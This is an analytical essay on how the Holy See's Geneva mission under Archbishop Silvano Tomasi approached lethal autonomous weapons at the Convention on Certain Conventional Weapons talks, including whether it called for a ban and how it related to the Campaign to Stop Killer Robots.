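# The Holy See under Silvano Tomasi and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

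## Tomasi, the Campaign and the first UN talks on autonomous weapons

From 13 to 16 May 2014, diplomats from more than 80 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva for the first meeting of states devoted solely to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, took part through its Geneva mission, led by Archbishop Silvano Tomasi. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign), a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), came to press for a pre-emptive ban, a treaty prohibiting the weapons before any army uses them. At the end of the week, the Campaign named the Holy See as one of five states that had called for such a ban. Did Tomasi's delegation in fact ask for one, and on which weapons? How much did the Holy See and the Campaign work together, and how similar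 were their reasons for opposing the weapons?

### The Holy See and its observer in Geneva

The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory in Rome that it governs. The Holy See, rather than Vatican City, exchanges ambassadors with other countries and joins most treaties. It has been a Permanent Observer State at the UN since 6 April 1964. A 2004 General Assembly resolution, *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations*, lists the rights that come with this status in an annex. The Holy See may speak in the Assembly's general debate, reply to other delegations, circulate its papers as official documents and co-sponsor draft resolutions that refer to it. It may not vote in the Assembly or put forward candidates.

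Observer status at the UN does not affect membership of a treaty, because each treaty sets its own conditions of entry. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to the copy of the convention on the website of RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network, any state that did not sign at the start can join later if it accepts at least two of the attached protocols. According to The Holy See (2005), it joined on 16 June 1997 and accepted all four protocols that then existed. It is therefore a full party to the CCW, with the same formal standing as Russia or the United States, although it can speak but not vote in the General Assembly.

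A Permanent Observer is the Holy See's equivalent of a member state's ambassador to the UN. He heads the mission, follows the work of the UN bodies in the city, delivers the Holy See's statements and leads its delegation in treaty negotiations. Tomasi called this "soft power" diplomacy. In a passage that the Jesuit magazine America reprinted, he explained that such diplomacy does not rest on military, political or economic strength.

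Tomasi was born in Italy in 1940, trained as a sociologist in New York and edited a journal on migration. He entered the papal diplomatic service only in 1996, as nuncio (papal ambassador) to Ethiopia and Eritrea. The Holy See's official biography, *TOMASI Card. Silvano Maria, C.S*, dates his time as Permanent Observer in Geneva from 10 June 2003 to 13 February 2016. No Vatican envoy to the UN there had served longer, according to McElwee's (2017) review of an 872-page collection of Tomasi's statements. Pope Francis chose Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, until then nuncio in Moscow, to succeed him (National Catholic Register, *Pope Francis Names New Permanent Observer to the UN in Geneva*). By September 2025 the post had passed to Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who addressed the parties to the cluster munitions treaty that month (Balestrero (2025), *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*).

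### The convention, its rules and its precedent

The CCW dates from 1980. Its main text is a short framework, and its protocols, now five, set the rules on particular weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded ordnance left from wars.

The convention is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which regulates how the parties fight whatever their reasons for fighting. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate on autonomous weapons:

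- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: they must do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing means that do less harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to break the other two rules.

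All three apply to any weapon, old or new. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. A CCW protocol goes further by setting rules for one kind of weapon, so that nobody has to argue about its lawfulness attack by attack.

Protocol IV, which states agreed in 1995, is the precedent usually cited for a ban on autonomous weapons. It prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it did so before any army had used them in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced, called it only the second such case in history, after the ban on exploding bullets in 1868. The Holy See was among the first 20 states to ratify it. One precedent in more than a century is weak support for another ban, but states agreed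 this one in the CCW, and speakers at the May 2014 meeting referred to it repeatedly.

The parties to the CCW take decisions by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal. This gives each of the large military powers a veto and a reason to stay in the talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, shows the effect twelve years later. In November 2026 the parties, by then 128, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules, although most countries had supported work toward a treaty. The Holy See formally has the same veto, but blocking proposals is of little use to a party that wants new law.

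### What Tomasi had done on cluster munitions

Tomasi had already been through one such deadlock. In November 2005 he asked the CCW for a moratorium on the use of cluster munitions and for a mandate to study them. These weapons scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area, and some of the bombs fail to explode and go on killing people for years. In September 2006 he told a CCW expert group that he had heard no convincing evidence that the weapons were legitimate, and that in any case "all arms are called legitimate before being prohibited or regulated" (speech carried by the Vatican's news service, VIS (2006)).

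The Holy See then joined Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden in proposing that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument. The November 2006 review conference did not reach consensus on the proposal. The Holy See (2006) expressed regret at the close and asked individual states to act on their own until the impasse ended.

A few months later, Norway took the question out of the CCW by inviting willing states to Oslo in February 2007 to start work on a treaty. The Holy See became one of the seven members of the Core Group that steered what became known as the Oslo Process. Landmine Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009), a country-by-country survey by NGOs, credits the Holy See with a leading role. At the Lima conference in May 2007, for example, its delegates attacked the argument that cluster munitions with a failure rate of 1 or 2 per cent were acceptable. They said that armies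 did not achieve such rates on the battlefield and that even 1 per cent would mean many innocent victims.

Tomasi led the delegation to the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, and his speeches there are the best evidence of how he regarded the NGOs. In his opening address, *Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions* (Tomasi, 2008), he recalled that NGOs, the ICRC and some countries had raised the problem for years without success. He called a partnership of states, international organisations and NGOs "the secret to a common success". Eleven days later, in a closing address under the same title (Tomasi, 2008), he spoke of the "spirit of partnership" his delegation shared with the Core Group, the other delegations, the ICRC and the Cluster Munition Coalition, the NGO alliance behind the ban. He told Vatican Radio afterwards that the Holy See had been a "bridge" between the various groups.

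Such thanks are common at the end of a conference, and the "bridge" is Tomasi's own assessment of his work. The Holy See's seat in the Core Group is stronger evidence, because it meant nearly two years of shared work toward a result that the NGOs also wanted. When the treaty opened for signature in Oslo on 3 December 2008, the Holy See was one of only four states to sign and ratify it on the same day. Speaking as the Vatican's foreign minister, Mamberti (2008) thanked the Coalition by name in *Intervention by the Holy See at the Oslo Conference*. He said the success could be repeated if a small group of countries with strong convictions included everyone with a part to play and set clear goals and a reasonable timetable. He warned that talks focused on technology or the balance of force risked going on without end or failing to reach consensus.

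The Holy See had backed the landmine ban earlier, signing the Mine Ban Treaty on 4 December 1997 and ratifying it ten weeks later, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a profile that covers both treaties. Tomasi was nuncio in Ethiopia at the time, so his documented work alongside disarmament NGOs begins with cluster munitions.

### The NGOs behind the Campaign

Several of the same people turned to autonomous weapons a few years later. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the new Campaign, had co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalls that in December 1999 it handed out a memo at the CCW arguing for a global moratorium on cluster munitions. In November 2003 it joined 84 other groups in launching the Cluster Munition Coalition, which it went on to co-chair with the British group Landmine Action. Landmine Monitor records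 that both organisations had central roles in negotiating the treaty. Thomas Nash, the Coalition's coordinator in 2008, spoke at the May 2014 meeting for Article 36, an NGO named after the rule on reviewing new weapons. Tomasi's delegation had sat through the Oslo Process with some of the organisations it met again in Geneva.

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the first long NGO report on the subject, in November 2012. The Campaign followed in April 2013. Its founders also included the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of roboticists and other scholars who brought technical knowledge that the older disarmament groups lacked. The coalition asked for a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which it called "killer robots" in the press. Earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions could count casualties and have survivors speak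 at conferences, but this one had to argue from what autonomous weapons would do if armies came to use them.

The coalition is now called Stop Killer Robots. In August 2026 it was still asking for negotiations to begin, now on "a legal instrument on autonomous weapons" (Stop Killer Robots, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). The paper describes autonomous weapons as already on the battlefield in Ukraine, so there is less and less that a ban could prevent in advance.

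### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Autonomous weapons first came before states in the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, proposed a moratorium in a report of April 2013 and presented it to the Council on 30 May. Twenty states replied, but the Holy See did not. Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted the CCW to take up the question, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014). The report is an account of the first year of diplomacy by the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch.

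In October, sixteen states backed that idea at the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York. France, which was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, indicated that it would propose a mandate. Wareham dates the Holy See's first statement on autonomous weapons to that meeting, on 14 November 2013, but Tomasi later said his delegation's statement there was entirely about armed drones.

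The parties adopted the mandate the next day. It instructed the chair to convene a four-day informal meeting of experts on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and to report on the discussion under his own responsibility. The mandate did not commit states to a negotiation or even to a definition, which helps to explain why none objected. Still, it came less than six months after the first debate, which was quick for a body that had failed to agree on cluster munitions.

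Accounts of the attendance in May 2014 differ slightly. Wareham gives 87 nations in her overview but later gives 86 governments, made up of 74 parties and signatories to the convention and 12 observers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*, published as the meeting closed, gives 87 countries, but its breakdown of 71 and 12 adds up to 83. The missing four may be the countries that the chair added to the list of participants on the last afternoon. The Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*, an independent report, also gives 87, so 87 is the better figure. Either total was a record for a CCW meeting of its kind.

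Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the talks. They opened with a general exchange of views, in which the Holy See spoke ninth. Outside experts then introduced sessions on technical, ethical, legal and operational questions, and delegates responded. Wareham's list of states that spoke in the wrap-up session does not include the Holy See. The Campaign brought 40 people, held an event every day and spoke in the plenary. The Nobel Women's Initiative submitted an appeal by 20 Nobel Peace laureates for a ban.

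Because the meeting was informal, it produced no agreed conclusions, only a four-page summary by the chair. The Campaign asked for a Group of Governmental Experts, a more formal kind of CCW body, and for weeks of discussion rather than days. Tomasi (2014), in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, asked on 13 November for a renewed mandate that would take account of the need to keep "an official trace" of the statements and debates. He added that the subject went beyond the CCW, which dealt mainly with IHL, and that states should eventually decide on "the indispensable measures".

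The parties renewed the mandate but kept the informal format, holding further expert meetings in April 2015 and April 2016. Tomasi was still in office for the 2015 meeting but left two months before the 2016 one. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists these two meetings and the first as the entire informal phase. At the end of 2016, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts that the Campaign had asked for two years earlier. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the parties extended the group's work in November 2023.

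## Whether the Holy See called for a ban, and on which weapons

On 13 May 2014, the date the Campaign gives for the Holy See's call for a ban, Tomasi came close to asking for one but did not. His delegation explicitly asked for a prohibition eleven months later. By then it had also decided which weapons it wanted to prohibit, and its choice differed from the Campaign's.

### The speech of 13 May 2014

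According to Wareham, five states "explicitly called for a ban": Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. She also summarised every speech, and her summaries for four of the five include a clear request. Ecuador wanted an international protocol prohibiting the design and use of the weapons. Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban through a new CCW protocol. Egypt said that the talks should lead to a prohibition and proposed a moratorium. On the last day, Cuba asked for a binding framework to prohibit the weapons before anyone used them. Her summary of the Holy See's speech contains warnings and a reference to Protocol IV, but no request for a ban.

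The full text of Tomasi's statement, which Vatican Radio (2014) published as *Archbishop Tomasi*, does not contain the words "ban" or "prohibit". Tomasi said that "meaningful human intervention" in decisions over life and death must always be present, and that his concerns called for "a multilateral approach to questioning the development and implementation" of the weapons. The Campaign's reading depends on his next sentence, which said that, as with the protocol on blinding lasers, it was "imperative to act" before the technology progressed and spread. He did not ask states to negotiate anything. He ended by asking them to recognise that human involvement is essential, that machines cannot replace moral reasoning, that development will lead to proliferation, and that taking the human out of lethal decisions is short-sighted.

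The setting favours the Campaign's reading. Protocol IV does little except ban a weapon in advance, so a speaker who holds it up as a model for action can hardly have a code of conduct in mind. Others at the meeting evidently took the precedent as an argument for a ban. Ecuador had called it an "excellent example" earlier that day while asking for a prohibition, and Mines Action Canada, a member of the Campaign, gave delegates a leaflet about it. On the last day, the Czech delegation, which doubted that states knew enough to regulate or ban anything, objected that autonomous weapons were nothing like blinding lasers.

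The Caritas in Veritate Foundation, outside Geneva, published the Holy See's papers on the subject in 2017 in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. Alice de La Rochefoucauld, who directed the foundation, wrote in her introduction that the mission had worked "from the beginning" for a mandate to negotiate a treaty banning LAWS. But the policy had long been explicit by then, so her recollection is weak evidence of what Tomasi meant in 2014.

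On the other hand, Ecuador cited Protocol IV and also asked for a ban, which Tomasi could have done too. In 2005 he had explicitly requested a moratorium on cluster munitions. His insistence on human involvement does not settle whether he called for a ban, since other delegations were just as firm. Germany said "we cannot take humans out of the loop" and Sweden said that humans should never be out of it, yet Wareham counted neither as calling for a ban. She also left out Austria, which asked for a freeze on current programmes. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, infers from the speech that the objection to autonomy seems to disappear once there is some meaningful human intervention. A state could promise such intervention without a new treaty.

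The Holy See therefore did not explicitly call for a ban. Its speech is still more naturally read as an implicit call for one, because of the sentence about Protocol IV.

### How the request became explicit

The Holy See had started more cautiously. In the opening paragraph of his *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013), which deals with both kinds of weapon, Tomasi supported a mandate "to start thinking about these important and urgent matters". The rest of the statement concerned drones, for which he wanted transparency, clear accountability and restrictions on use. He later described the statement as purely about drones, which was not quite right.

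In November 2014 Tomasi told the parties that he would not repeat the position the Holy See had stated in May. He hoped for "indispensable measures", which could have meant a ban or something weaker.

The Holy See's position became clear on 16 April 2015. In an address published by Vatican Radio, Tomasi said "it is wise to prohibit" robotic weapons that can kill and that escape effective human control, and he spoke of "the prohibition we advocate". His mission distributed a longer paper with the same date, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprinted. In one passage the mission insisted that completely autonomous robots be "definitively prohibited", but in the last sentence it wrote more cautiously that the risks were great enough that "we can envisage asking for their prohibition" and for an end to the research behind them. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*,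 an account for the Arms Control Association, placed the Holy See in a small group that "continued to call for a ban". The word "continued" implies an earlier call, but Morley did not quote one.

A year later, the mission put its request for a ban in the title of a working paper, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, dated 7 April 2016. The paper closes with an appeal to the CCW to make "a courageous decision of prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons", as it had with other arms. Jurkovič, who had succeeded Tomasi, presented the paper on 11 April and asked for collective action against both the development and use of these weapons. Catholic Online (2018) reported that the Holy See's delegate was still using almost the same words in November 2018, when he asked for a "courageous and enlightened decision".

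### The Campaign's list

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016) listed nine states that wanted a ban, and the list grew in the 2017, 2018 and 2020 editions.

| Edition | States | Added, with the year of the call |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 9 | Pakistan (2013); Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Cuba (2014); Ghana, Bolivia, State of Palestine, Zimbabwe (2015) |
| May 2017 | 19 | Algeria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Argentina, Venezuela, Guatemala (2016) |
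| April 2018 | 26 | Brazil, Iraq, Uganda (2017); Austria, China, Djibouti, Colombia (2018) |
| March 2020 | 30 | El Salvador, Morocco (2018); Jordan, Namibia (2019) |

All four editions and Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries, date the Holy See's call to 13 May 2014. If the call is dated to 16 April 2015 instead, the Holy See moves from fourth to joint fifth with Ghana, which made its call the same day, but it is still among the first states to ask for a ban.

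The bans the others had called for varied widely in scope. China joined the list in April 2018 with an asterisk, because its ban would apply to the use of the weapons. The 2020 edition adds that China did not mean their development or production, which Human Rights Watch found unsurprising in a country so advanced in pursuing them. China could build and stockpile the weapons under its proposed ban, while Ecuador, on the same list, wanted to outlaw their design.

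Other entries and omissions are also hard to reconcile with the label. Colombia qualified in April 2018 by asking for a treaty to retain meaningful human control. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, used the word "ban" that September, but Germany stayed off the list, and Human Rights Watch noted that its officials had not supported treaty negotiations. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 member states, asked for an instrument with "prohibitions and regulations". The Campaign recorded this in a note without adding the members individually. It seems to have counted states that had themselves supported a new treaty that would forbid something. Tomasi's appeal to Protocol IV barely meets that criterion.

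### Which weapons the Holy See wanted to prohibit

The 2015 formula would prohibit a weapon if it can kill and if the people responsible for it could lose effective control over it. In the longer paper, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprinted, the mission explained that losing control means the weapon could, "by its own initiative", leave the limits that the responsible authority had set. The mission then defined an autonomous weapon as one that can innovate, adopting behaviour its user has neither foreseen nor prescribed. Such a weapon can by definition escape control, so the prohibition would cover it.

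In one respect, the Holy See asked for more than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its mission wanted the same prohibition to cover automatic weapons, or weapons that are "not completely autonomous", if they could kill and get out of control. It stated directly that autonomy was not what it wanted to forbid.

How much more the formula would ban depends on how literally one takes the possibility of losing control. In the same paper, the mission pointed out that no software is entirely safe from bugs, viruses and hacking, and that nobody can guarantee absolutely that an armed robot will never do what its user has forbidden. A strict reading would therefore outlaw a large share of modern computerised weapons. The phrase "by its own initiative" suggests a narrower reading, which covers dangers from what the machine is built to do but not from ordinary breakdowns. The mission did not choose between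 the two readings.

The narrower meaning, in turn, leaves some weapons out. A weapon could choose its own human targets yet stay within the area, hours and kinds of target that a commander has fixed. Such a weapon has not escaped control as the formula describes it. The mission probably would not have accepted it, since it wrote in the same paper that nobody could reasonably entrust distinction and proportionality to robots. But the formula alone does not rule the weapon out, so the case for excluding it has to rest on that passage.

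In 2016 the mission replaced the single formula with a definition and a set of criteria. An autonomous weapon was now one "capable of identifying, selecting and triggering action on a target without human supervision". Human control over a robot with some autonomy could be "significant" on three conditions:

- Supervision: a person can switch off the autonomous mode at any time.
- Predictability: the people using the robot know all the ways in which it may behave, even if they cannot tell which of them it will choose at a given moment.
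- Environment: they know the boundaries of the area, the people and objects in it, and the events likely to occur there.

The mission wrote that an armed robot working without supervision, or in surroundings its users do not fully know, was "likely to pose serious problems" of law or ethics, even if it was non-lethal. But it asked for a prohibition only on lethal autonomous weapons. A supervised weapon in a crowded street could fail the paper's strict standard for good control and still not count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

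The editorial of the 2017 volume discusses a still narrower ban. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, both of the mission's staff, divided machines into controlled, supervised, autonomous and "innovative" ones. Innovative machines teach or reprogram themselves. They wrote that "we must certainly consider" prohibiting research on and development of innovative armed robots, whose programming, piloting and learning no human supervises, and that they did not oppose systems that remain under a person's supervision. An editorial does not bind the Holy See as a statement to the CCW would, but this one shows that people inside the mission had not settled on one boundary. Mauri reads the 2016 criteria more broadly, as also covering supervised weapons that act too fast for any human reaction to have an effect.

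### The Campaign's test, and three examples

The Campaign focused on human control over the attack itself. Human Rights Watch defined the weapons it wanted banned as those that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". This definition depends on whether a person exercises real judgment over each use of force, which is a separate question from whether the machine stays within its limits.

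At the CCW in April 2018, Human Rights Watch went further and called a duty of meaningful human control and a ban on development, production and use "two sides of the same coin", provided that the control was truly meaningful. On that view, Tomasi had asked for a ban in May 2014 by insisting on human intervention, but so had Germany and Sweden, which also insisted on it. Pakistan and India, which were on opposite sides of the ban question, both distrusted the idea. Pakistan said at the 2014 meeting that human control was a vague notion and no substitute for prohibition, and India feared that the concept could legitimise the weapons. Their distrust was reasonable, because an army can claim to meet a duty of control by seating an operator in front of a screen, whereas a ban on a defined type of weapon leaves less room for dispute.

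Three invented examples illustrate where the tests agree and where they do not.

A warship's gun may track incoming missiles and fire at them by itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. Such a gun follows a fixed programme, so the 2015 formula does not cover it unless the crew could lose control of it. It meets the 2016 criteria if the crew also knows which ships and aircraft are nearby. The Campaign would ask whether the operator can judge anything in the few seconds available. Mauri's reading of the Holy See raises the same doubt, though he sets aside weapons aimed at objects such as missiles.

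An armed drone that flew over a city and rewrote its own targeting rules as it learned would fail every version of the Holy See's test. It could adopt behaviour that nobody prescribed, and its users could not know everything it might do or everyone in the streets below. It would also fail the Campaign's test, because no person would judge its attacks. If an operator had to approve each shot, the Campaign's objection would weaken, but the Holy See's would remain as long as the drone could rewrite that rule too.

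Suppose an automatic gun guards a closed road and fires at any vehicle that crosses a line. Its crew can stop it by radio, but if the link fails, it will keep firing at vehicles after the time they planned to reopen the road. The gun doesn't learn or invent anything, so it falls outside Abi Ghanem and Saldi's category of innovative machines. The 2015 formula, read broadly, covers it from the day it is installed, because the crew could lose control of it. The Campaign's position clearly covers it once the link has failed, but less certainly while the link works and a person is supervising.

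### What each side asks for now

After 2016 the Holy See's requests moved closer to the language of treaty drafting. For the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 it submitted a working paper on translating ethical concerns into "a normative and operational framework", the phrase the parties were using for a possible outcome. That same month it expressed disappointment at how little the experts had done to start negotiations on a binding instrument, according to *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Zengarini, 2021). Holy See (2024) still referred delegates to the working paper.

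In August 2024 Balestrero added a request for a moratorium. News outlets summed up his speech differently, much as observers had in 2014. Catholic News World ran the headline *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024), while WFIN ran *Holy See urges 'moratorium' on development of autonomous killing weapons*. The requests for a ban and a moratorium are compatible, since a moratorium can hold until a treaty replaces it.

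By 2025 the Holy See was as direct as Ecuador had been in 2014. In New York on 22 May, it said that it "strongly supports" a legally binding instrument prohibiting LAWS by 2026 (Holy See, 2025). It also said that life-and-death decisions must remain under "meaningful human control", the standard used by the NGOs, whereas Tomasi had spoken of effective control in 2015.

Pope Leo XIV repeated the request on 30 October 2026, urging the states about to meet in Geneva to move toward a ban (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). At the Seventh Review Conference in November, the Holy See submitted a paper asking for a moratorium and a binding treaty. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the ban would cover autonomous weapons that choose people as targets. This scope differs from that of 2015 and would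 not include the warship's gun, which shoots at missiles.

The Campaign's members had reached the same position in a different way, and no longer ask for a ban alone. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch time killer robots* (2021) urged states to support a treaty that would ban systems that target people and set rules to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The Holy See did not necessarily take its wording from the NGOs, however. Silverman reported that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC also called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line".

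The Campaign has changed how it counts supporters as its demand has changed. In 2020 it counted 30 states. During the November conference it announced a count of 98, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two numbers measure different things, because a state can support a binding instrument without wanting to ban a whole class of weapons.

States have moved closer to agreeing on what a LAWS is. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the CCW's GGE on LAWS provisionally describes it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the Holy See's 2016 definition and does not include the 2015 concern about weapons that escape control.

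States agreed on a description but not on opening negotiations. ABC News reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations before the November 2026 conference. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument with no clear content or settled legal status. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

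## The Holy See's ties to the Campaign and to the Nobel laureates' appeal

The Holy See never belonged to the Campaign, and Tomasi's delegation did not publicly endorse it. The Holy See and the Campaign did work together, according to a 2017 account published by a foundation close to the Holy See's mission, but no document shows that either changed the other's position. Calling the Holy See "aligned" with the Campaign is therefore ambiguous, since the word could mean membership, endorsement, cooperation, or only that the two reached similar conclusions separately.

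### Membership and endorsement

In May 2014 all 51 members of the Campaign were NGOs. They worked in two dozen countries, and nine sat on its steering committee, according to the Campaign's *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014). The Campaign also kept a list of governments that wanted a ban, but being on it did not make a state a member. Journalists sometimes missed the difference. Christian Today's *Killer robots in warfare won't bring peace, says Archbishop*, for example, reported that at least 22 countries had "signed up for" the Campaign.

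States could still endorse the Campaign's work, and several came close to doing so in May 2014. Austria referred to questions raised by the Campaign and its members, and Norway praised the line-up of the Campaign's side events. Wareham recorded that 14 of the 26 states that spoke on the last day acknowledged the role of civil society. Tomasi did not mention the Campaign or any other NGO in his speech of 13 May, which Vatican Radio printed in full. Nor did he mention one in his CCW statements of November 2013 and November 2014, or in his April 2015 address (Vatican Radio 2015).

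Tomasi had given the Cluster Munition Coalition more credit in 2008, but that was at the end of a successful negotiation, and in 2014 there was no treaty on autonomous weapons yet. Later Holy See delegates acknowledged public pressure in general terms. In November 2018 one told the CCW that the growing participation of states, "civil society and the scientific community" showed how urgent the matter was (Catholic Online). In 2024 the Holy See welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna as a sign of a growing public conscience "that cannot be ignored".

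### The 2017 account of working contact

The best evidence of cooperation is in Alice de La Rochefoucauld's introduction for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation. She recalled that the mission, along with some states, the ICRC and the Campaign, had worked "from the beginning" for a mandate to negotiate a ban, and said that the effort was continuing.

La Rochefoucauld edited the 2017 volume with Stefano Saldi of the mission's staff. Both were close enough to the mission to know about a partnership with an NGO coalition, and they had no obvious reason to invent one. Saldi and his colleague Antoine Abi Ghanem had also helped Tomasi with *The Vatican in the Family of Nations*, the collection of his Geneva statements. The Holy See's Permanent Observer in Geneva is president of the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's board and its legal representative, according to the Foundation's *Impressum*. The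 Foundation organises UN side events at the mission's request, supplies expert analysis and runs the mission's intern programme.

La Rochefoucauld gave no dates, meetings or names, however, and "from the beginning" does not fit the mission's public requests, because neither of the mandates that Tomasi supported in November 2013 and November 2014 was a mandate to negotiate. The contact may have started in 2013 and the common goal may have come later. By her account, the treaty would ban LAWS "as defined in the first part of this publication", so the mission did not simply adopt the Campaign's definition.

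The Campaign's report on the May 2014 meeting neither confirms nor contradicts her account. Wareham described a meeting with the French chair in December 2013, a strategy meeting of 50 NGO representatives in London in February, and lobbying in countries from Italy to New Zealand. She wrote that campaigners met diplomats "from various countries" during the week in Geneva, but did not say whether the Holy See's were among them. The Campaign's four side events that week each drew more than 100 delegates. Wareham did not list the Holy See as a co-host of any of them and mentioned no joint paper.

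The Campaign later put the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's volume on its website, where it describes the book as containing "all of the Holy See's UN statements on killer robots". The Foundation left out the statements of November 2013 and November 2014, as well as Tomasi's shorter address of April 2015. The Campaign evidently thought the volume useful to its cause, but posting it does not show that the Campaign worked on it.

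### Dominique Lambert

Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur in Belgium, wrote the three studies that fill the first half of the volume. He had also spoken at the May 2014 talks, as one of two experts in the session on ethics the day after Tomasi's speech. The other was Peter Asaro of ICRAC, one of the Campaign's founding organisations.

In Wareham's summary of the two talks, Lambert called robots "vital" for dirty, dangerous or boring jobs, but said that armed ones needed clear criteria and must never operate without a human in the loop. Asaro wanted states to establish a norm of meaningful human control over every use of violent force. Neither their similar conclusions nor their appearance on the same official panel shows that they coordinated. Wareham identified Lambert by his university and did not connect him to the Campaign or the Holy See.

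Lambert's connection with the mission was clear by 2017 and may have been older. In its April 2015 paper, the mission had judged military robots by their "anthropological coherence", roughly whether a tool made to free people ends up enslaving them. Lambert proposed a "principle of anthropological consistency" in the 2017 volume. He may have helped with the mission's paper or taken the idea from it. Either way, the mission had an academic of its own to consult and did not depend on the NGOs for its ethical arguments.

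### Pax Christi and the interfaith declaration

The Campaign itself had Catholic ties. PAX, the Dutch peace organisation formerly called IKV Pax Christi, co-founded the coalition and sat on its steering committee. Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement based in Brussels, also belonged to it by 2021, when it had grown to 180 organisations. Jonathan Frerichs, Pax Christi International's disarmament representative in Geneva, said that many organisations and governments agreed that nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to a machine, and that "the Holy See has said it as well as anybody" (Sadowski, 2021, *Push to ban 'killer robots' gets a boost from the Vatican*).

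Frerichs was speaking for a Catholic NGO, and such groups do not represent the Holy See at the UN. The same distinction applies to the interfaith declaration, which many senior Catholics signed but the Holy See's UN mission did not.

PAX was already asking for signatures on 1 February 2014, the date of its *Interfaith declaration* (2014). The full text is available from the German Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt as *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. The signatories called robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life". They expected the weapons to kill civilians eventually, and thought that nobody could then be held legally responsible. They also expected leaders to go to war more easily if their own soldiers were not at risk. They named and described the Campaign, and asked all governments to work towards a ban on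 developing, producing and using the weapons, which was the Campaign's full demand.

PAX and Pax Christi International launched the declaration at the CCW's annual meeting on 13 November 2014, with more than 70 signatories (PAX (2014)). Six months later, PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) listed more than 100 people and about 30 organisations. The Catholic signatories included Fouad Twal, the Latin Patriarch of Jerusalem, and Louis Raphaël Sako, the Chaldean patriarch in Iraq. The heads of several religious orders in Rome also signed, along with the president of the International Union of Superiors General, which brings together the leaders of women's orders. Neither Tomasi nor the mission is on the list.

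Tomasi addressed the CCW on the day of the launch. He spoke about autonomous weapons, explosive weapons in cities and armed drones, but did not mention the declaration. The Campaign mentioned it in its *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 13-14 November* (2014), citing faith leaders and Nobel laureates as proof of growing support.

Tomasi did not sign the declaration, but that is poor evidence that he disagreed with it. The declaration was a petition to governments, and the Holy See, as a party to the CCW, was one of those it addressed. A diplomat has good reason not to sign a petition to the states he negotiates with, especially when it is also addressed to his own side. The Catholics who did sign gave the Campaign the support of church leaders, but not that of the Holy See.

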